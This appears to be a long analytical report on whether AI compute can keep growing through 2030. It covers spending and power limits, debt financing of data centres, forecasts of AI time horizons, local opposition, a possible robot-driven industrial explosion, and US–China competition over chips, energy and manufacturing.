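Money limits the fastest path almost immediately. That path would have required about $1.7 trillion of spending in 2026, but Epoch AI expected AI investment only to approach $1 trillion a year. By the end of 2029, it would need over 900 GW of power, nearly twice the average electricity use of the United States.

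The 2.5-fold path fits 2026 well, since it requires about $1 trillion that year. It requires $2 trillion in 2027, almost double what analysts expect, and nearly $4 trillion in 2028. Power becomes a serious obstacle at about the same time. The path reaches 156 GW at the end of 2028, which is what the consulting firm McKinsey projects data centres will need in 2030, according to The Information.

Only the third path fits the energy forecasts. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of US industry used in 2025. Modern Power Systems reported an earlier forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI that US capacity would rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW.

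Efficiency may improve faster than 30% a year. In 2025 newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the largest companies' capital spending grew about 70%, which suggests efficiency improved by closer to 60%. At that rate, the 2.5-fold path would need about 205 GW and $3.7 trillion in 2030. That much power seems more attainable, but the spending is still three times what analysts expect.

The leading AI companies could delay a slowdown for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of that compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years.

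### How a 2024 forecast compares

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a single training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They found that power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. They expected a training run to have access to about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million), and identified packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production.

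The chip estimate still looks possible but demanding. If spending levels off, 100 million H100-equivalents would be nearly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030, and one company would need all of them for a single model.

Training runs have fallen well behind the trend of about fourfold growth a year that Sevilla and colleagues studied. From GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in early 2023, that rate would have led to about 2 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 for recent leading models, some 20 times less. This doesn't refute the study, which was about whether companies could sustain that growth, not whether they would choose to. Companies have kept buying chips very quickly but have used more of them for experiments and for serving customers.

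Later forecasts for the largest training runs in 2030 are in the same range as the 2024 study's. Epoch AI expected these runs to draw 4 to 16 GW. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so companies would have to link several sites to reach the upper end. Ostrovsky thinks they could link them with fibre-optic cable.

### Why spending can't grow like this indefinitely

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share of capital spending at about 75%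 for a slightly larger group of companies.

Until recently these companies could pay for data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. On those trends, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

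The results for that quarter came close to the prediction. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. The four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital spending over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Bank of America expects the five companies to burn through $163 billion in 2027, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, conto salato per le big tech* (2026).

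A company can spend more cash than it brings in by borrowing, selling shares or using up savings, but lenders and shareholders eventually want their money back, so revenue has to catch up. The equipment also wears out. Google puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the industry spent $1 trillion a year in the same proportions, it would eventually need $650 billion a year to replace old equipment. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026, after growing fivefold in five months.

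National income also limits how much can be invested in AI. According to Epoch AI, $1 trillion of AI investment equals 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. If that investment kept growing 70% a year while the US economy grew 5%, it would reach about 21% of US GDP four years later, roughly what the country now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. AI investment could reach that level only if people consumed less, other investment collapsed, foreign savings paid for it or the economy grew much faster.

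Compute can keep growing rapidly for long only if the economy grows faster. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more compute. Epoch AI considers this loop the only way the leading companies' compute could keep growing fourfold a year once they use most of the world's supply.

### Can borrowing postpone the limit?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. It cites a project that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the project.

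About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion. The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

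Together these loans come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, which suggests Huang's figure of $50 billion is about right. They also show that an AI company can pay for hardware worth several times its annual revenue. But the 2.5-fold path would need about 20 projects of that size in 2026 and 280 in 2030. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to support more than 20 GW in total through 2028.

The guarantees also leave much of the risk with companies whose finances are already stretched. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations, and its free cash flow was negative. The five largest spenders had committed more than $3 trillion in total, some of it payable over 30 years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), citing figures compiled by Bloomberg. If AI revenue fell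 short of expectations, the guarantors and the borrowers would be in trouble at the same time. Borrowing can probably fund rapid growth through 2027, but it makes later growth depend even more on revenue.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI that can do long tasks. Their model assumes that time horizons depend on effective compute and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies add experiment compute, so it rules out a software-only explosion.

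They then use the fact that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute doubles half as often, time horizons do too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. Going from there to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, requires 3.8 doublings. That takes about 16 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, or 33 months if compute growth halves.

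Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

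The paper checks this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which keeps training methods roughly constant. Time horizons rose with training compute much as the theory requires over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this makes the delays longer, with AI that can do week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

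The forecast's dates are already outdated because it used a seven-month doubling time and horizons have been growing faster. The proportionality may still hold. Kaplan's figures show that most Claude models released in 2026 used modest training compute, but the forecasting model counts experiments as well as training, and Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

If it does hold, progress would slow severely on the path where spending levels off. World AI compute would grow about 46% in 2030, or 0.55 doublings, compared with 1.7 doublings a year at the 3.3-fold rate. Each doubling of the time horizon would take about three times as long, although the leading companies could soften the slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the chips.

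### Local opposition to data centres

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Across 10 states, CNBC counted 41 measures that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

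The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. From 2020 to 2025, prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often rose less than the national average, perhaps because utilities could spread the cost of existing power lines over more sales. In early 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame poor forecasts by the grid operator instead. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

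Air pollution is a clearer problem in some places. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that then levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

Developers can respond to a lost vote by building elsewhere. The votes covered a small part of the country, and developers already work on many sites at once. Anthropic's project uses five data centres from several developers, so losing one would not stop the rest. But a replacement site needs a large power connection, permits and equipment, and a developer who has spent years obtaining them can't take them to another town. A lost vote could therefore delay a project by a year or more, even if the company finds another site.

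On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection and may keep the cost off other customers' bills. But most of these plants burn gas, so they can worsen the pollution that people object to. A less disruptive option is for data centres to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours a year, would free 76 GW of existing US capacity. That is most of what US AI data centres might need in 2030. However, operators would first have to solve significant technical problems, and few want to interrupt a training run on hardware that costs billions of dollars.

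## What if AI and robots build the factories?

The projections of chips and power to 2030 assume that people keep building the factories, power plants and data centres. If robots could do that work, including making more robots, the number of available workers would no longer limit production. Rapid growth could follow, which Forethought calls an "industrial explosion".

Suppose the world's robots and robot factories can build enough new robots and factories to double capacity every year. Capacity is then 32 times as large after five years. If doubling takes three years, capacity grows only about threefold in five years (2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2). Both are exponential growth at a constant rate. The growth rate rises only if the doubling time falls, for example because robots get better at building robots.

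### From human hands to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) expects AI to begin by directing human workers. A person wearing a headset could follow expert instructions for a job they had never trained for, and people who lost office jobs to AI could move into factories and construction. Forethought argues that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. No large economy has grown that fast, and nobody has tested at scale how much AI managers would improve physical work.

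Robots would then replace the human workers. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year.

Much later, production could move to tiny machines that assemble materials at the molecular scale and copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for the physical economy doubling every week.

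The evidence for such speeds comes from experience curves and biology. The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the time needed to copy a robot factory started at 12 months and fell 20% with each doubling, it would be about six weeks after ten doublings. Fast copying is also physically possible, since a fruit fly grows from an egg to an adult in under two weeks. But engineers don't know how to build a fly, and an experience curve for one kind of machine is weak evidence about a completely different technology, so the one-year estimate has much better support.

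### What sets the doubling time?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from US government statistics. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder uses both sets of tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. The method goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief and the mathematician John von Neumann.

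With a single industry, the calculation reduces to

growth rate = s × (1 − a) ÷ k

Here k is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, a is the part of that dollar spent on materials, energy and replacing worn-out equipment, and s is the share of the remainder that goes into new capacity. Suppose k is $0.80, a is $0.45 and the industry reinvests all of the remainder. The growth rate is 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or about 69% a year with continuous compounding, and capacity doubles in about one year. If people consume half of the remainder, doubling takes about two years. It also takes about two years if the industry reinvests all of the remainder but needs twice the machines and buildings for each dollar of output.

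In the real economy, s is small. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder finds that without a shortage of workers, output would double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays "well under two years", and reinvesting only half of output gives 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of what the economy would have to build.

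The estimate assumes 2017 production methods, which people designed for human workers, so better methods could make growth faster. But it also assumes an economy that already has everything in the right proportions, while today's has too few machine tools and almost no autonomous robots. Binder therefore models the transition separately, using 71 broader sectors, and finds that total output would take several years to double after AI became able to do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. At first, prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might employ more people than before.

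### Has industry ever grown this fast?

Parts of an economy have doubled their output in a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. They did this by converting car plants and hiring workers from other jobs, which an entire economy can't do. China's steel output, a better guide to broad industrial growth, rose about fivefold between 2000 and 2010, a doubling time of a little over four years.

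The stock of factory robots has grown more slowly than wartime aircraft production. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). At that rate the number doubles every eight years. China's stock doubled in three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (IFR, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025). These robots weld, lift and assemble in fixed routines, and people still build and run most of the supply chain that makes them.

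| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Forethought's robot factories; Binder's estimate with full reinvestment | 32-fold |
| 20 months | Binder's estimate with half of output reinvested | 8-fold |
| 3 years | Factory robots in China, 2021 to 2024 | 3.2-fold |
| 4.3 years | Steel production in China, 2000 to 2010 | 2.2-fold |
| 8 years | Factory robots worldwide at the 2025 growth rate | 1.5-fold |

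A one-year doubling time for all of industry would therefore be about four times faster than China's steel boom, and would have to continue without workers and machines from elsewhere. People did the work in every earlier expansion, so the historical record doesn't rule this out, but the estimate rests on calculation alone.

### Software, hardware and output together

Besides robots building more robots, AI could accelerate industrial growth by speeding up research on chips and other technology, and a richer economy could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects together. As in the equation for software progress, ideas in each field get harder to find. But in this model, research and automation in one sector also make research in the others more productive, and higher output finances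 further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified example shows why the combination can accelerate when no part of it would on its own. The amount of research AI can do depends on the efficiency of its software, the performance of each chip per dollar and the money available for chips, multiplied together. Suppose a doubling of AI research effort eventually leads to:

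- 0.6 doublings of software efficiency
- 0.3 doublings of chip performance per dollar
- 0.2 doublings of spending on chips, because the economy has grown

Since the three effects multiply, their doublings add up, and AI research effort grows by 1.1 doublings. Each round of research then makes a slightly larger one possible, so progress accelerates. With software alone, a doubling of effort would return only 0.6 doublings, and progress would slow. Any two of the effects would also return less than one doubling.

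Hardware research may contribute a lot even if AI does little of it. Forethought estimates that each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Suppose AI does 5% of this research, and a 1% increase in its work raises total effort by 0.05%. Doubling AI labour then adds about 5% × 5 = 0.25 doublings of computation per dollar. If *r* for software is 0.8, too low for a software-only explosion, the combined return is 1.05. But the historical figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, so the return to AI labour alone would be lower.

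Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity, where the equations give an infinite value, within six years. Infinite growth is very unlikely in practice, given Ord's argument about generation times, so the six years are more useful as a rough guide to when growth would become extremely fast.

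The result also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues find that the tasks people still do don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. This condition resembles Tadepalli's capability condition for software research, but it is harder to meet for industry because the remaining tasks include laboratory experiments, building work and repairs.

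Automating physical production has a more direct effect on growth than automating research. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation, Forethought estimates a 75% chance that progress would accelerate if AI improved both software and chip technology, rising to 90% if AI and robots also produced the chips. In a gradual scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology can't accelerate progress without new factories. Progress in that scenario starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast much later.

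So if *r* is below 1, AI could still eventually improve quickly, but the fast period would start later and depend on industry.

### Mining, energy, permits and human tasks

Raw materials are an obvious limit to this kind of growth. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow the economy, and that the Earth has enough minerals for an economy many times larger. Forethought adds that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer materials. These are good answers about cost, but they don't address time as well. A new mine can take a decade or more to open, and an economy doubling every year would need more metal long before then unless robots and faster permits shortened the wait.

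Cheap oil, however, would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double, because these need more equipment than fossil fuels for the same amount of energy.

Some work may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take more than four years. This assumes people can switch jobs. A former accountant can probably learn to carry parts around a building site in a few weeks, but can't quickly replace a specialist who adjusts chipmaking equipment, and a shortage of one essential supply could hold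 up the rest of production.

The one-year estimate also requires no new scientific discovery, because it assumes only existing technology. Slow physical experiments would matter far more for molecular manufacturing, and for training robots in the first place. Robots at a training centre that opened in Cixi, China, in May 2026 are expected to get far less practice than AI gets at coding. The centre has 40 robots, and its operators expect a little over 90 hours of useful training a day in total, or just over two hours per robot, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

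Lack of demand seems a weaker objection. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Governments might also want more weapons. But someone has to pay for the first robot factories before most of that demand exists.

Permits and public opposition are harder to assess. Binder expects regulation to slow construction but not stop it, because a state or country that refused robot factories would become poorer than its neighbours. That may be true over several decades, but moving a project can delay it by a year or more, as it can with data centres.

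Most of these replies show that an obstacle would delay an industrial explosion rather than prevent it. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But a delay of that length would take up all the time left in a forecast that ends in 2030.

### What robots can do in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly from a small base. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two lower worldwide figures, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. According to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot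 shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If shipments then grew fivefold every year, they would reach about 30 million in 2030, which is the scale Binder expects within a few years of an industrial explosion starting.

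Few of the current humanoid robots help to make anything, though. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the third-quarter growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Robots that greet visitors don't speed up the production of more robots. Factories installed over 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, and the IFR forecasts 806,000 for 2029. If installations follow that forecast, the world's stock will grow by less than 60% in four years, even if no robots wear out.

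Humanoids in factories mostly do one narrow job each. The Chinese company Aitu tests robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. It reports a 97% success rate, but only for one type of product and fabric. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that the robots can't yet run a whole production process without people. On a line for seat-belt parts, a robot from another Chinese maker took as little as 12.9 seconds to do a step that took a worker about 18. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots that move parts into trolleys are "still slower than humans", according to a BMW vice-president quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

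The economics are also far from those of an industrial explosion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked 24 hours a day and replaced labor paid at $30 an hour. Aitu estimates 18 months for its own robots at their current efficiency. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply than humanoids, and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Binder expects robots of many shapes, so this is a bigger problem for makers of humanoids than for Binder's argument.

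Binder argues mainly that robots are held back by their control rather than their hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them, so a machine with a skilled enough controller can already do delicate work. AI that could do every remote job could be that controller. The factory trials partly support this. Lou considers handling unfamiliar materials a key unsolved problem, and that problem is largely one of control. But running all day also puts heavy demands on a robot's parts and cooling.

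Robot control is improving fast. The American company Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes they had never seen, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Tasks counted only if the robot finished them completely, but a 44% failure rate would still be far too high on a production line.

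### How much could happen before 2030?

Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can do individual jobs, and to start using them widely for several connected jobs between 2028 and 2030. On that schedule, robots in 2030 would still be far from running the supply chain that makes them.

Much faster progress in AI would bring the dates forward, but perhaps not to before 2030. If AI able to do all white-collar work arrived at the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think possible, electricity generation in Binder's model would not double until around the end of 2031. At the usual construction speed, a chip factory begun at the start of 2028 would open in 2030 at the earliest. AI directing human workers needs little new equipment, so it could have effects sooner and might shorten some of these times.

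Even a fully developed industrial explosion would not at first make AI compute grow faster than it has recently. If robots doubled the number of chips and power plants every year, and compute per watt rose 30% a year, capacity would grow 2.6-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold recently. But rapid growth could last longer, because a growing industrial base could supply power and equipment that today's economy can't afford.

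An industrial explosion large enough to affect chip supply before 2030 is very unlikely. Robot production could still grow many times over by then, and a country that starts early would enter the 2030s with more of the factories, parts suppliers and trained robots that later growth depends on.

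## Which countries control chips, energy and manufacturing?

No country controls every stage of AI hardware production. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they depend on Taiwan to manufacture the processors, on South Korea for most of the high-bandwidth memory and on the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits. China refines most critical minerals, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has by far the world's largest manufacturing industry, but it makes only a small share of the world's AI chips.

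### Existing stock, yearly output and room to expand

Existing AI compute, yearly chip production and the capacity to expand are concentrated in different countries. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yearly output of AI chips depends mainly on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and China has the most spare electricity for new data centres.

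| Input | Outside China | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | United States 72% | About 10% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia over 60% of existing compute, Google and Amazon much of the rest | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Lithography machines | About 100%, led by the Netherlands | About 0% |
| Factory capacity for advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan | About 7% |
| Production of older types of chip | United States and partners 51% | 40% |
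| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea 85%, United States 15% | Just starting |
| Capacity for conventional memory (DRAM) | Mostly South Korean and US companies | 16% |
| Refining of 20 strategic minerals | Largest refiner of one | Largest refiner of 19 |
| Electricity generated in 2024 | United States about 4,400 terawatt-hours | About 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Growth in electricity use in 2024 | United States about 3% | About 7% |
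| Power available for AI data centres in 2030 | United States under 140 GW | 280 GW |
| Industrial robots in use in 2024 | 2.6 million in all other countries | 2 million |
| Manufacturing output in 2023 | United States about 17% of the world total | Nearly 30% |

Most of the figures for chip production, minerals and available power come from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. The shares for high-bandwidth memory are based on where each company is headquartered.

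National shares of advanced packaging are harder to determine, but TSMC has a clear technical lead. It plans to increase the size of its largest packages from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single chip in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, which will let Nvidia put more processors and memory in each package. The United States is short of grid equipment, and Japan and South Korea are preparing to make more of it.

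Trade figures are a poor guide to control. Allianz Trade estimates that Japan accounts for 3% of global trade in AI-related goods, compared with 18% for China, 12% for Taiwan and 6% for South Korea. But one of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese, and a factory that can't get one essential machine may be unable to produce anything.

The Gulf states have energy and money to invest, but they import their AI chips. Huawei tried to sell small quantities to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but failed under the threat of an American backlash. War also threatens the region's plans. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion.

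### How Rhodium Group scores the two sides

Goujon and colleagues compare China with a group they call the G7+. It consists of the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. They divide digital technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and score each side from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant).

The scores mostly measure shares of world production by location. For example, the G7+ makes 98% of the machines that implant ions in silicon, so it scores 3.9. The study averages the scores for individual products to score each part of a layer, then averages those to score the layer. Where production shares would be misleading, it adds the size of the home market or a measure of technical ability.

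On this scale, China dominates critical raw materials (3.0 to 0.3) and connected devices such as phones, drones and robots (2.6 to 1.2). It also leads in energy (1.6 to 1.3). The G7+ dominates semiconductors (3.2 to 0.6), cloud infrastructure (3.1 to 0.9) and digital applications (3.1 to 0.8), and leads slightly in communications networks. The two sides tie in AI models at 2.7.

The G7+ has a large lead over China in semiconductors only if its members are counted as one bloc. The United States alone scores 0.7, barely above China, and its partners account for the other 2.5 points. The American position in chips is therefore strong only as long as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands keep cooperating. Goujon and colleagues consider China the only country with a credible path to self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

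Averaging also hides bottlenecks. The semiconductor score gives lithography no more weight than wafer cleaning, although China can buy cleaning machines from its own companies and has no domestic substitute for advanced lithography. The tie in AI models comes from combining capability with downloads of models that anyone can run. Chinese developers had 41% of those downloads in 2025 and American developers had 31%. But every model that advanced the frontier from 2023 until the study appeared was American, and Chinese models trailed by three to fourteen months.

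The study then describes two scenarios for 2035, which it presents as results of policy choices, not as predictions. In "Winning", the G7+ countries pool their markets, keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks and develop other sources of minerals. In "Game Over", they quarrel over trade, loosen their export controls and fail to expand their power supply. China's share of advanced chip capacity then rises to 25%, and China makes half of the memory.

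In both versions, China leads in raw materials (2.5 to 1.3 in "Winning") and the G7+ leads in semiconductors (2.2 to 1.8 in "Game Over"). The energy scores change more, from a G7+ lead of 1.8 to 1.6 in "Winning" to a Chinese lead of 2.6 to 0.8 in "Game Over". The latter also assumes that no sudden leap in AI turns the American lead into self-reinforcing dominance, so it excludes a software-only intelligence explosion.

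### What limits Chinese chip production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents to 23 million, because Huawei's average chip is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100 and Nvidia's to about 3.9. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

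China's chipmaking is held back partly because SMIC, its most advanced chip manufacturer, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC has to use older machines to build up fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more defects. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5- to 7-nanometre generation until at least 2030. TSMC can already fit about twice as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects it to keep that advantage.

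TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of the chips SMIC makes with its newest processes work, so most Chinese designers use an older process. Even with that one, about four in five chips made for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, miss their targets, Tom's Hardware reports. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

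But SMIC's processor production is growing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if a quarter of its capacity went to them and yields were very poor. If half its capacity went to them and half the processors worked, it could make enough for more than 6 million.

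High-bandwidth memory is now the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, 430,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei mostly stockpiled before American controls began, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out this year.

ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. It could devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Yet if Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Two changes partly offset each other:

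- Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory falls from 73 times Huawei's to 11 times.
- The compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times.

Multiplying each pair gives an overall gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The 2026 gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in total output because these figures leave out chips that use foreign or slower memory.

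In an optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is many times its present output, but less than a fifth of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Nvidia forecast depends on customers spending far more than they do now, so the gap will be smaller if spending levels off.

Comparing chips by computing power may also understate Huawei's strength in some uses. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on its computing power. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese memory rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei can also link thousands of weaker chips into one system, though its software is immature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and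 returned to Nvidia.

### What limits American expansion

In the United States, power and construction are the more common obstacles. Goujon and colleagues don't expect large additions to the power supply before 2030 beyond those already planned, because of waits for grid connections, permits and equipment. They put the supply for American AI data centres at under 140 GW, not far above the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks the centres could need by then.

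China could supply 280 GW at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour, partly because most of its coal plants run well under half the time. But Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation, so 280 GW would support only as much computing as about 110 GW of data centres with American hardware, roughly enough to match the United States. Without enough chips, China can't use most of that power for AI.

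A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives a rough check on the energy penalty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with OpenAI's figure of about 1.1 kilowatts. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

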